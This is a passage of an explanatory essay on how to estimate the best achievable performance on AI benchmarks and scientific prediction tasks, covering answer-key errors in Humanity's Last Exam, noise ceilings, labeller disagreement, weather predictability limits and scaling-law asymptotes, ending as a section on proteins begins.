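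Ríos traces the errors to the organisers' decision to keep only questions that leading models failed. When a question's answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked as failing. If experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and the models can answer 80% of the sound ones, the filter keeps 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, raising the error rate from 5% to 21%. Human review was supposed to catch wrong keys, but according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that had passed its own checks.

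The benchmark's makers got lower numbers in their own review. An updated version of *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) puts expert disagreement with the answers at 15.4% overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The figure is 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to count a question as disputed, so part of the gap between 18% and FutureHouse's 30% may come from the counting rule. A disputed answer also isn't necessarily wrong.

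A larger revision, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), came from the Chinese company Alibaba. Outside experts checked every question, the team compared the official answers with repeated attempts by several AI models, and the team's own experts made the final decisions. They passed 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Some of the corrections changed only the worked explanation, which doesn't affect the score. Of the faults they classified in biology and medicine answers, though, 97% were wrong answers rather than vague or incomplete ones.

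Correcting the exam raised models' scores by roughly 7 to 10 points. GPT-5.2 went from 33% to 43% overall, and from 14% to 52% on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, this implies that about a quarter of the questions had changed. The gains were largest in physics and in biology and medicine, so anyone comparing subjects on the original exam would have underrated AI in biology relative to, say, chemistry.

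The improvement may be partly circular, because AI models helped find the errors and then scored better on the corrected questions. Experts made the final decisions, but a model's confident answer could have swayed them in doubtful cases. The models' confidence is still a useful clue to errors in the key. GPT-5.2 had often been sure of answers that the original key marked wrong, and the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy fell by more than half on the corrected questions. When several strong models confidently give the same answer and the key marks it wrong, it is worth the small effort of checking the key before concluding that the field has hit a limit.

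These error rates considerably reduce the headroom. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard lists Claude Fable 5 at 55.5% on the original exam, which is 44.5 points below 100%. If the disputed 15.4% of answers are all wrong, the headroom is about 29 points, and if a quarter of the questions are faulty, it is about 20. These figures are rough because a model can also match a wrong answer in the key, either by luck or because the key was in its training data. A score well above the supposed noise ceiling would mean either that the model had matched wrong answers or that the error estimate was too high.

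In September 2026 the makers released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 of the questions, on which the newer Claude Fable 5.2 scores 80.2%. Both the model and the questions have changed, so the difference from 55.5% can't be attributed to either change alone. Running one model on both sets, as Zhai and colleagues did with their revision, would separate the two effects.

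## Computing a ceiling from noise, chance and theory

The best AI score so far is a poor guide to the best possible score, so estimating a ceiling requires evidence beyond AI results. Researchers can repeat laboratory measurements to see how much the results vary, check how often people labelling the same data disagree, or, for a physical system such as the weather, use a theory of how errors grow.

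### Repeat measurements

Suppose a laboratory measures how well each of 1,000 molecules dissolves in water, then measures them all again. The two results for a molecule usually differ, because each is the true value plus some error. Researchers can calculate the noise ceiling just from how closely the two sets of results agree.

The calculation uses variance, the average squared distance of a set of numbers from their mean. Call the variance of the true values T and the variance of the errors E. If the errors are random and unrelated to the true values or to each other:

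1. Each set of measurements has variance T + E.
2. The two sets have only the true values in common, so the correlation between repeats is r = T / (T + E).
3. A perfect predictor gives the true values. Its correlation with one set of measurements is the variance they share, T, divided by the product of their standard deviations, √T × √(T + E). That simplifies to √(T / (T + E)), which is √r.
4. Any other predictor's correlation with the measurements is its correlation with the true values multiplied by √r. No correlation is above 1, so no predictor can beat √r, except by luck on a small test or by knowing something about the errors.

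If T is 64 and E is 36, the repeats correlate at 0.64 and the ceiling is √0.64 = 0.80. A model that scores 0.56 therefore has 0.24 of headroom, rather than the 0.44 measured from 1. Step 4 also gives the model's correlation with the true values, which is 0.56 / 0.80 = 0.70. Geneticists similarly use heritability as a ceiling on predictions from DNA.

The ceiling for a model is higher than 0.64. A perfect model would agree with an experiment better than a second experiment does, because the second experiment adds errors of its own. The same applies to scores that measure error. *The maximal and current accuracy of rigorous protein-ligand binding free energy calculations* reports that experiments on how strongly a drug binds to a protein differ by about 1 kcal/mol on average, roughly a fivefold difference in binding strength. If two experiments are equally noisy, a perfect method would differ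 from either one by only about 0.7 kcal/mol.

Averaging several repeats raises the ceiling, because random errors partly cancel. The average of k repeats has error variance E/k, and putting that into step 2 gives the Spearman-Brown formula for the reliability of an average:

r_k = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With four repeats and r = 0.64, the reliability of the average is 2.56 / 2.92 = 0.88, and its square root gives a ceiling of about 0.94. The same model that scored 0.56 would now score about 0.66.

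#### How close models were in chemistry

In *Are we fitting data or noise?*, Crusius, Cipcigan and Biggin (2024) calculated performance limits for nine datasets that researchers use to test models in drug discovery and materials science. They estimated the experimental error in each dataset, using repeat measurements where they could find them. They then added random noise of that size to the published values and scored the noisy values against the originals. They did this 1,000 times and averaged the scores.

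The table compares these limits with the best models found in the literature. For the scores marked as errors, lower is better. Most of those errors are in log units, where one unit is a factor of ten.

| What the model predicts | Score | Best model | Computed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding strength, many proteins | Correlation | 0.845 | 0.95 |
| Binding strength, one enzyme (BACE-1) | Root-mean-square error | 1.32 | 0.69 |
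| Solubility in water | Mean error | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Preference for fat over water | Mean error | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Band gaps of materials | Mean error (electronvolts) | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Yields of a chemical reaction | Variance explained | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Passage through an artificial membrane | Variance explained | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Passage through gut cells (Caco-2) | Mean error | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Whether a molecule blocks BACE-1 | Ranking score (ROC-AUC) | 0.86 | 0.84 |

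The first five datasets had clear headroom in 2024, and the reaction yields had almost none. On the last three, the best model beat the supposed limit.

The error estimate for the gut-cell data may have been too high. Crusius and colleagues took it from a comparison of ten compounds across seven laboratories, and the measurements in the dataset may be more consistent than those in the comparison. For the membrane data, the researchers who built the model had split the molecules at random into training and test sets, so the training data may have included molecules very similar to those in the test set. Chemistry World's *Benchmark flaws may be distorting AI drug-discovery leaderboards* describes an audit of 51 drug-discovery datasets that found conflicting labels and overlap between training and test data in many of them.

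The result for blocking BACE-1 probably has a simpler explanation, which is that the ceiling of 0.84 was too low for a model that gives graded scores. ROC-AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random active molecule above a random inactive one. Crusius and colleagues calculated the limit by comparing yes-or-no labels with noisy yes-or-no labels. A model with graded scores can do better because noise mostly flips the labels of borderline molecules, which the model can put in the middle of its ranking.

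The method can also overestimate a ceiling, because the published values already contain errors and adding noise to them compares noisy data with noisier data. In the example with T = 64 and E = 36, it would give a ceiling of about 0.86 instead of 0.80. The difference is small when the error is small relative to the spread of the data.

The ceiling depends on that spread as much as on the error. Crusius and colleagues assumed the same experimental error, 0.69 log units, for two sets of binding strengths. The set covering many proteins spans 9.75 log units and has a correlation ceiling of 0.95, while the BACE-1 set spans 6 log units and has a ceiling of 0.89. Adding more molecules of the same kind to either set would make the estimate of its ceiling more precise but would not raise the ceiling.

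#### More accurate than the test can show

A noise ceiling limits the score a model can get, but not necessarily how accurate the model is. Kolmar and Grulke (2021), in *The effect of noise on the predictive limit of QSAR models*, tested this on eight molecular datasets, ranging from quantum calculations to animal toxicity. They treated the published values as true, added 15 levels of random noise, and trained several types of model on the noisy data. They then scored each model against both the noisy values and the original ones.

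As the noise grew, the models' error rose quickly when measured against the noisy answers but hardly changed against the original ones. In a typical case, a model of how molecules divide between fat and water, each unit of added noise raised the error by 0.41 units against the noisy answers and by 0.03 against the originals. Random errors in the training data largely cancelled out, so the models were often more accurate than a test against noisy answers could show.

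This simulation used purely random noise. If a miscalibrated instrument always reads too high, a model trained on its readings will learn to predict values that are too high. But when the errors are random, a model whose measured performance has reached the noise ceiling may still be improving. Crusius and colleagues suggest training on plentiful noisy data and testing on a smaller set of careful measurements, which would reveal any such improvement.

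### Disagreement among labellers

The questions in some tests have no true answer. If 70% of people would call a comment angry and 30% would call it sad, and a model is marked against one person chosen at random, the model's best strategy is to answer "angry" every time, which will be right 70% of the time.

The ceiling depends on the marking rule. If the answer is the majority vote of three people, "angry" wins 78% of the time, so the ceiling rises to 78%. With a very large panel, it would be close to 100%. Disagreement between people can show that a model is near its limit only if the score and the ceiling use the same rule.

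A harder problem is that most datasets have only a few labels for each item. If three people label the angry-or-sad comment, they all agree 37% of the time, which makes the comment look unambiguous. The other 63% of the time they split two to one. The average apparent disagreement is therefore 0.63 × 1/3 = 21%, although the real figure is 30%. Counting so few labels makes the irreducible error look too small and the ceiling too high.

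Careless labelling has the opposite effect. Someone who clicks the wrong button creates disagreement unrelated to the comment, so counting all disagreement as real ambiguity makes the estimated ceiling too low.

Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, measured how much these choices matter. The main dataset, GoEmotions, has about 58,000 short texts with an average of 3.4 labellers each. With the emotions grouped into seven categories, a representative classifier was wrong 38.8% of the time. The share of that error that appeared irreducible depended on the method:

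- 38% when Inoshita counted labels after filtering out estimated carelessness
- about 52% when counting the labels as they stood
- 90 to 103% with methods that correct for having few labellers

The classifier has about 24 percentage points of headroom by the first method and none by some of the others. A figure above 100% is impossible for a true ceiling, so Inoshita treats it as a warning that the ceiling is wrong or that test data has leaked into training.

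A claim that "AI" has reached the ceiling for a task can also depend on which model was tested, because a weaker model naturally has more headroom. Inoshita compared five models using the same correction method. For the best one, the irreducible share was 101%, which suggests saturation. It was 92% for another model of the same general type, which had an error of 41.9%, and 73% for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

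Inoshita also found that a larger model did no better than the small ones, and concluded that the small ones were already at the ceiling. The result is weak evidence for a ceiling, because the larger model had trained on the same kind of labels and may have had the same weaknesses. The only large language model in the comparison was GPT-4o-mini, tested with one prompt.

Inoshita accepted a claim only if it held under the least favourable assumptions. The one claim that did was that at least about a third of the classifier's error on this dataset is irreducible. The headroom could therefore be anything from zero to about two-thirds of the error.

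Researchers can also estimate the ceiling from a probability for each item instead of a count of votes. If the probabilities are unreliable, they can first calibrate them against the recorded answers. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, warn that calibration alone is not enough. In their example, the calibration method replaces every probability with 50%. These probabilities are perfectly calibrated because half the answers are yes, and they imply that nobody could be right more than half the time. But the irreducible error is zero, so a perfect predictor would never be wrong.

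### A limit from theory: the weather

A theory can set a limit on performance at a task before anyone has come close to reaching it. Computer scientists, for example, have conjectured limits on how fast any program can solve certain problems. Such a limit is only as reliable as its assumptions, and researchers are now using AI to test the assumptions behind the two-week limit on weather forecasts.

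Lorenz argued that small errors in a weather forecast's starting conditions grow faster than large ones, so each halving of the starting error adds less useful forecast time than the one before. If errors always doubled in two days, every halving would add two days, and better instruments could extend forecasts indefinitely. But if the first halving adds two days, the next adds one, the next half a day, and so on, the total gain never reaches four days, however good the instruments become. Meteorologists call this limit the butterfly effect, although many people use the name for any sensitivity to small changes.

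*Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) describes how this is thought to happen in the atmosphere. Tiny errors grow fastest in storm clouds, and within 6 to 12 hours two nearly identical forecasts have completely different clouds. The differences spread outwards as waves in the air and then grow to the scale of whole weather systems. After about two weeks they affect even the largest weather patterns on the planet.

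The number is less settled than its fame suggests. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, by Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim, traces it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who extrapolated from an early computer model in which errors doubled every five days. Lorenz later acknowledged that his 1969 model left out processes that matter in the real atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim cite more recent simulations that put the limit at about 15 to 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 days in the tropics.

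Selz and Craig ran their own test with a conventional, physics-based weather model. They made sets of forecasts whose starting conditions differed by amounts ranging from today's typical uncertainty down to a thousandth of it. Each reduction down to about a tenth extended the forecast range by the same amount. Below that the gains shrank, and the range levelled off at 12 to 13 days. The exact figure depends on the researchers' choice of how much disagreement between forecasts to tolerate. In a set of slides, Craig and Selz put the remaining headroom at about one more week of forecast range and see the most potential in better estimates of the starting conditions.

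#### The experiment that went past two weeks

Vonich and Hakim ran GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, on past weather and compared its forecast with what happened. Because GraphCast is a neural network, they could calculate how a small change to each starting value would affect the error. They repeatedly adjusted the starting values to reduce the error and reran the forecast, gradually fitting longer stretches of weather.

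They did this for 732 starting times in 2020. The error ten days ahead (a weighted average of squared differences) fell by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. In a group of 61 forecasts fitted to 32 days of weather, skill stayed above the usual threshold for a useful forecast until day 27.5. The 33-day figure mentioned earlier is the last day on which the forecasts were still statistically better than the unadjusted ones. The adjustments were about as large as the normal uncertainty in the starting conditions, so the adjusted conditions were still plausible.

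The obvious objection is that the method used future weather to choose the starting point. Someone who tries several thousand starting numbers in a random-number program will almost certainly find one that reproduces ten known coin tosses, but that number won't help predict the eleventh. The weather method did better than this, since forecasts fitted to only the first 14 days remained more accurate than ordinary forecasts until about day 30. But day 30 is 16 days after the last weather the procedure had used, so that part of the result is roughly consistent with the old limit.

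Vonich and Hakim have a stronger argument, based on a 32-day fit in which they could adjust only about 1.6% as many starting values as there were weather values to match. If small storms kept pushing the large weather patterns in unpredictable directions, a model that can't represent small storms should not be able to follow the real atmosphere for four weeks from any starting point. Theirs did, so they infer that small errors may affect the large patterns only weakly.

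That inference is hard to assess because part of the gain was probably specific to GraphCast. The adjusted conditions cut the error at day four by 62% in GraphCast but by only 21% in Pangu-Weather, another AI model. Some of that difference came from converting the data to suit Pangu-Weather's different design.

#### Do AI models have a butterfly effect?

Critics also doubt that an AI model can test the limit. If small errors grow too slowly in the model, the weather will seem more predictable than it is. Selz and Craig gave six AI models, including GraphCast, the same tiny starting differences as their conventional model. None reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way.

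Some of the models showed no limit, since each reduction in the starting error extended the forecast by the same amount of time. Others seemed to have one, at about 15 to 17 days in the clearest cases, but the cause was rounding errors in the computer. In two models this noise disappeared when the researchers used a different type of processor, so the apparent atmospheric limit depended partly on the hardware.

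In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) tested four newer models that produce a range of possible forecasts, and also found that the models struggle to reproduce the fast early growth of small errors. The clearest example was NeuralGCM-ENS, in which differences at a scale of about 400 km started more than ten times weaker than in a conventional model and never caught up. The other three models started with differences near the maximum at that scale, so the test was less informative about them. All of these runs also began on a single date in June 2021.

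*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to training data that leave out small and fast processes. The team tested this on a simplified mathematical atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. An AI model trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well but had no butterfly effect. A model trained on everything had rapid error growth much like that of the simplified atmosphere, but its forecast errors were about seven times larger than the first model's.

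They found a similar pattern in Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions that step forward 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. The 24-hour version was skilful for 9.3 days and had no butterfly effect. Small errors grew much faster in the 1-hour version, but it was skilful for only 2 days. This comparison is less clean than the one with the simplified atmosphere, because the 1-hour version has to take 24 times as many steps and its designers never meant it to run for days. The 1-hour version also produced small-scale variation that barely exists in the real data.

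So AI models may forecast well partly because they learn the average effect of small storms without simulating each one. This makes them unreliable for finding the limit, though still useful for forecasting. Conventional models have weaknesses too. Selz and Craig estimated the limit with a version that had a 20 km grid and didn't simulate storm clouds directly, because the version that does needed too much computing power to run that many times.

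The two sides also measure different things. Selz and Craig measure how long nearly identical forecasts stay similar, while Vonich and Hakim measure how far ahead a better starting point can still reduce the error. A real forecast that stayed skilful well past two weeks, made without data from the period it predicts, would do much more to settle the question than another simulation. Until someone makes one, two weeks is a reasonable but unproven estimate of the ceiling for day-by-day forecasts.

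### Checking a computed ceiling

A computed ceiling is too low, and hides real headroom, if:

- **The calculation leaves out information that the predictor could have.** If two laboratories measure solubility at different temperatures, part of their disagreement is not noise. A predictor that knows the temperature can beat a ceiling that treats it as noise.
- **The repeats are worse than the answers in the test.** *Physics-Based Solubility Prediction for Organic Molecules* reports that laboratories commonly disagree about solubility by 0.5 to 0.7 log units, but by only 0.17 for 100 compounds whose data experts had carefully selected and corrected. Someone who used a typical error of 0.6 to judge a test on those compounds would conclude that a perfect predictor has a mean error of about 0.48, when it could get down to about 0.14.
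- **Someone has used the agreement between two repeats, or two people, as the ceiling.** In the first example, that would give 0.64 instead of 0.80.

It is too high, and promises headroom that isn't there, if:

- **All the repeats have errors in common.** Suppose that, of 100 units of variance, 49 come from the true values, 15 from a contaminated batch used in every repeat, and 36 from random error. The repeats still correlate at 0.64, so the formula still gives 0.80, but a perfect predictor of the true values would score only 0.70. A model that learned the effects of the contamination could score higher while being less accurate.
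- **The answers in the test are noisier than the repeats.** One technician who repeats a measurement on the same afternoon will usually get closer agreement than a dataset collected from 50 laboratories.
- **There are only a few labels per item, and nobody has corrected for it.** Three people who happen to agree are not good evidence that everyone would.

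## Reading a ceiling off a scaling trend

For many tasks, nobody has repeated the measurements or worked out how the errors grow, so the record of AI results is the only evidence about the ceiling. The usual approach is to fit a curve to that record and see where it levels off.

### The standard curve

The best-known curve comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), usually called the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced. Its researchers trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and described their losses with one formula:

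loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters, a model's adjustable numbers. D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The second and third terms are the penalties for having a finite model and finite text. A and B set the size of these penalties, and a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. With a = 0.35, close to the fitted value, halving the second term takes about seven times as many parameters.

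As N and D grow without limit, both penalties approach zero and the loss approaches E, the asymptote. The researchers interpret E as the entropy of natural text, the irreducible term H(Y | X) in the earlier formula for loss. But nobody measures E directly. It is the loss that remains after the fitting program attributes the rest to the other two terms.

### How far the asymptote moves

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, checked the fit for Epoch AI. They didn't have the original results, so they reconstructed 245 of them from a chart, working out each model's loss from the colour of its dot. They then refitted the same formula, leaving out five runs it described badly.

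The table compares the values of E. The last column gives the loss above the asymptote that each fitted formula predicts for a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the same as Chinchilla. The units are nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

| Fit | E | Loss above the asymptote |
|---|---|---|
| Original paper | 1.69 | 0.23 |
| Re-analysis, 240 runs | 1.82 | 0.16 |
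| Re-analysis, including the five odd runs | 1.89 | 0.12 |

Between the first row and the last, E rises by only 12%, but the headroom almost halves. Headroom is the difference between two much larger numbers, so a modest error in E has a large effect on it.

The original team has confirmed that the fit was poor because their fitting program averaged the errors instead of adding them, which made it stop before it had found the best values. The program also produced margins of error so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 training runs. In the re-analysis, the colours gave each loss only to within about 0.01, and the stated standard error for E, 0.03, doesn't include the effect of dropping five runs, which moved E by 0.07.

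The Chinchilla paper's practical advice, to increase model size and training text at about the same rate, still held after the correction. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) reports a separate reconstruction that supports both the correction and the advice. So a fitted curve can be good enough for planning the next model even if it estimates the limit poorly.

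Recent work suggests the problem is common. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and searched for curves that matched each set at least as well as the one the usual method returns. They then extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data. The most and least optimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss. Part of that spread arises because the usual method often misses the best fit. But in a test on artificial data, two curves both within 1% of the best possible fit still differed 75-fold. Mlodozeniec and Frei therefore recommend calculating the whole range of predictions from near-best fits.

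The estimated asymptote also depends on the choice of formula. For *Scaling Laws for Code*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained 117 models on computer code. The standard formula gave an asymptote of 0.22, while a more flexible one, in which the benefit of extra data depends on model size, gave zero. The flexible formula also predicted three larger runs better, with errors of about 1% or less, compared with 1.7 to 3.5% for the standard formula.

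Luo and colleagues suggest that scaling on code may have no theoretical ceiling. Taken literally, this means that loss could approach zero, which is hard to believe because a model would have to predict every comment and variable name with certainty. The flexible formula probably predicts the next training run better but still gives the wrong limit.

Different models can also imply different limits for the same text. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) fits curves to how loss falls as a model sees more of the preceding text. For one large collection of web pages, the curves for four families of models had asymptotes of 0.71, 0.72, 0.76 and 0.84 bits per character. If the asymptote is a property of the text, at most one of these values can be right.

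The best result so far gives a firmer bound, since the lowest possible loss can't be higher than a loss some model has already reached. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) runs its analysis both with its working asymptote of 0.593 bits per byte and with 0.638, the loss of the best model it measured, Kimi-K2-Base. The headroom is about 7% of the current loss if the asymptote is 0.593 and zero if it is 0.638. If even 0.593 is too high, the headroom is larger than 7%.

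#### When the asymptote is a shortage of data

Suppose a laboratory trains larger and larger models on the same 10 billion tokens. With the re-analysed Chinchilla values, the third term of the formula stays at 0.46, so the loss levels off at 2.28 instead of 1.82. With a trillion tokens, it would level off at 1.90. A researcher who saw only the 10-billion-token runs might call 2.28 irreducible, although training on more text would remove most of the excess over 1.82.

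*Scaling Laws for Masked-Reconstruction Transformers on Single-Cell Transcriptomics* (2026) is an example of this difficulty in biology. It describes models that fill in hidden measurements of gene activity in individual cells. The researchers trained six sizes of model three times each, using 200,000 cells, and converted the fitted asymptote into about 2.3 bits of remaining uncertainty per hidden value. They call this estimate preliminary and say a full one would need runs that also vary the amount of data. Because the number of cells was fixed, the 2.3 bits may include the effects of too few cells, measurement noise and real randomness, and only the last would be a limit that biology itself imposes.

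### Lower loss and useful results

Even a correct value of E would be a ceiling on how well a model can predict text, not on how well it can do useful tasks. Loss is an average over every token, while success at a task may depend on very few of them. Suppose a laboratory protocol of 1,000 tokens contains one number that decides whether the experiment works. If a model's probability for the right number rises from 10% to 90%, its average loss falls by only about 0.003 bits per token, which would be almost invisible on a chart of loss. A model can also lower its loss by getting better at predicting punctuation and stock phrases, which would not help the experiment.

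Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how scores changed as loss fell. Scores improved smoothly enough to fit a simple curve on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores jumped suddenly, rose and then fell, got worse, varied erratically or showed no trend. Models improved on more than 39% of the tasks, because the sudden jumps were also improvements, though hard to predict.

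The pattern for a given task could change with the setup. On a test of common-sense questions, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another that used different models and answer formats. The second study seemed to show no trend on BoolQ, a reading test, apparently because its models' losses were too similar to reveal one. Someone comparing a few models of nearly equal quality could mistake the lack of a visible trend for a plateau.

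Loss is a better guide to ability when all the models have trained on the same data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites research in which models trained on the same data to equal loss had similar abilities, even if they differed in size and design. Ability could still jump at a particular loss rather than improve smoothly. Companies rarely train competing models on the same data, so the models' losses are a weaker guide to what they can do.

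### Two curves with the same past

Researchers can avoid the detour through loss by plotting test scores against time. Scores often follow an S-shaped curve, which starts slowly, becomes steep and then flattens towards a top. One common formula is:

score = T / (1 + c × r^(−t))

T is the top of the curve, t is the time in years, r sets the speed of growth, and c sets the starting point. The midpoint is when the score reaches half of T.

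The table shows two such curves, with t = 0 in year 1. One levels off at 100% (c = 99, r = 2) and the other at 40% (c = 42, r = 2.16).

| Year | Curve with a top of 100% | Curve with a top of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 3.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 | 7.5% | 7.7% |
| 5 | 13.9% | 13.7% |
| 6 | 24.4% | 21.1% |
| 8 | 56.4% | 33.6% |
| 11 | 91.2% | 39.3% |

The curves are never more than 0.3 percentage points apart in the first five years, but by year 11 they differ by 52 points. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves a score of 14% by about one point, so nobody could tell from those early results which curve they were following.

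The curves match because, well before the midpoint, the 1 in the formula hardly matters and the score is close to (T/c) × r^t. This is exponential growth that depends on T and c only through their ratio, so a curve with a much lower top can produce nearly the same scores if its c is lower too. The scores start to indicate the top only when growth slows noticeably, which on the lower curve happens around its midpoint, between years 5 and 6. A fitting program given only the first five scores would still output a value for T, even though they barely constrain it.

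### Do trends differ by field?

In METR's comparison of fields, self-driving improved much more slowly than software. METR's measure, the time horizon, suits questions about ceilings because it has no maximum. If a horizon stops growing, the reason can't be that scores are nearing 100%.

But a time horizon makes sense only if longer tasks are harder. Predicting the winner of a fair raffle has no time horizon, because studying past draws for a year helps no more than studying them for a minute. The comparison therefore can't include fields where chance sets a very low ceiling.

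METR first measured horizons on software and research tasks that take people between one second and 16 hours. For the best models released since 2019, the horizon doubled about every seven months, and possibly every four months in 2024. In January, METR (2026) published results from an updated set of tasks, which again gave a doubling time of about seven months (196 days) for the whole period. The two figures agree partly because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models.

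Parts of the trend also depend on very few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models in 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range with only 14 tasks in the set. A company that happened to train its model on similar tasks could have shifted the curve noticeably.

The trend has been hard to extrapolate even in software. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, from March 2026, a METR researcher revisits forecasts made a month earlier. When the forecasts were made, the best measured model succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a person five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied that length would rise to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. By March, the researcher considered the software forecasts much too conservative.

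METR's time-horizon measure had saturated by August, according to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026). A time horizon can grow without limit, but METR can't reliably measure one much longer than the longest tasks in its set.

METR reports similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. It also warns that an eight-hour horizon corresponds roughly to what a new employee could do in eight hours, which is less than someone experienced in the job could do.

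Epoch AI finds that scores on different benchmarks are highly correlated, even across fields, and offers two possible explanations. Companies may be working on each field separately, for instance by buying training data for it, or the scores may reflect one general ability. If the first explanation is right, a field could more easily fall behind when good data is scarce. Epoch AI also raises the possibility that, as models spend longer thinking, performance will plateau earlier in fields where answers are hard to check, but it doesn't claim to have found this.

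Neither explanation rules out different ceilings. If one test has a noise ceiling of 60% and another has one of 98%, scores on both can rise together for years before the first levels off. We therefore can't infer much about each field's headroom from similar growth rates.

### Epoch AI's extrapolations for biology

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, extends benchmark trends in several sciences, including molecular biology. For each benchmark, Epoch AI kept the scores that were probably the best at the time, rescaled them so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1, and fitted an S-shaped curve against time. The curve doesn't include computing power or the amount of data.

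The method fixes the top of the curve at a perfect score. In the example with two curves, that would mean choosing the one with a top of 100% before looking at the results. Epoch AI acknowledges that errors in an answer key may make a perfect score impossible, but expects this to have little effect on the fit because most of the scores are well below the top. That is reasonable, but scores well below the top also can't show whether it is at 100% or 85%. The extrapolations estimate when AI would solve a test on the assumption that nothing stops it, so they can't be evidence for that assumption.

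These forecasts also cover only tests on which AI was already improving, because flat scores give no trend to extrapolate. In 2025, AI had not yet made clear progress on BixBench, a test of complete data analyses in biology. Selecting forecasts this way will make a field look easier for AI to advance in than it is.

For molecular biology, Epoch AI made three main projections:

- On PoseBusters-v2, which tests predictions of how a small molecule such as a drug sits against a protein, AI was on course to solve the test within a few years.
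- On ProtocolQA, a set of questions about laboratory procedures, AI was on course to succeed without multiple-choice options by 2030, though with large uncertainty.
- Reliable prediction of whether any two proteins interact would take longer, and Epoch AI described its curve for this as highly uncertain.

None of these dates has passed, so results from late 2026 could confirm a projection early but not refute one. The same report was too cautious about mathematics. Epoch AI was unsure when AI would prove substantive results on its own, though it thought this plausible before 2030, and AI did so in 2026. This is only weak evidence that the biology projections are also too cautious, because a computer can check a proof, while predicting how molecules behave requires specialist data that must be collected through experiments. Epoch AI considers that data a likely bottleneck.

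Solving these tests would also leave much of the field unsolved. Epoch AI noted that while scores on tests like PoseBusters were rising, models struggled to do better than chance on a more realistic 2024 test of which small molecules bind to a protein. An extrapolation applies to the test that supplied the scores, and applying it more broadly requires separate evidence that progress on that test carries over.

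### How to test a claimed ceiling

If a chart has AI results in a field levelling off, with an asymptote drawn just above the latest point, four checks would show how seriously to take it.

1. **Fit the results with and without an asymptote.** For losses, compare the standard formula with one in which E is zero. For test scores, compare an S-shaped curve whose top can move with one whose top is fixed at the best possible score. If both describe the results about equally well, the results don't establish a ceiling. If the version with an asymptote is clearly better, report the range of asymptotes that fit almost as well as the best one.

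2. **Hold out the newest results.** Fit each curve to the older results only, then see which one predicts the rest. In the earlier example, the two curves predict 24.4% and 21.1% for year 6, a gap that a test of 1,000 questions could probably detect. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, also recommend checking whether the errors follow a pattern, which can reveal that the slope or the asymptote is changing. Passing this check is only a start. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the standard formula described the Chinchilla runs well when fitted to all of them, but predicted held-out runs less and less accurately as the gap in compute grew.

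3. **Try several scores.** Plot the odds as well as the percentage, separate the easy questions from the hard ones, and look at other tests of the same skill. If results flatten on only one score, that score is probably the cause. If a time horizon flattens, check whether the test still has tasks long enough to measure a longer one.

4. **Ask which input stopped growing.** In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train the largest models was growing four- to fivefold a year and their datasets 2.7-fold, and that public text might run out before 2027. If a field's results flattened when its supply of new measurements did, a shortage of data is the simplest explanation. The best test is to add data and see whether results improve. If the inputs kept growing and several scores flattened anyway, a ceiling becomes more plausible, and it is worth paying for repeat measurements to find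 out where it is.

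## Proteins: a plateau that depended on the data and the score

Proteins carry out most of the functions of living cells. Each is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds, and biologists write the chain as a string of letters called its sequence. The chain folds into a three-dimensional structure that largely determines what the protein can do. A mutation that swaps one amino acid for another may leave the protein working as before, make it work badly or stop it working, and the mutated protein's fitness is how well it works.

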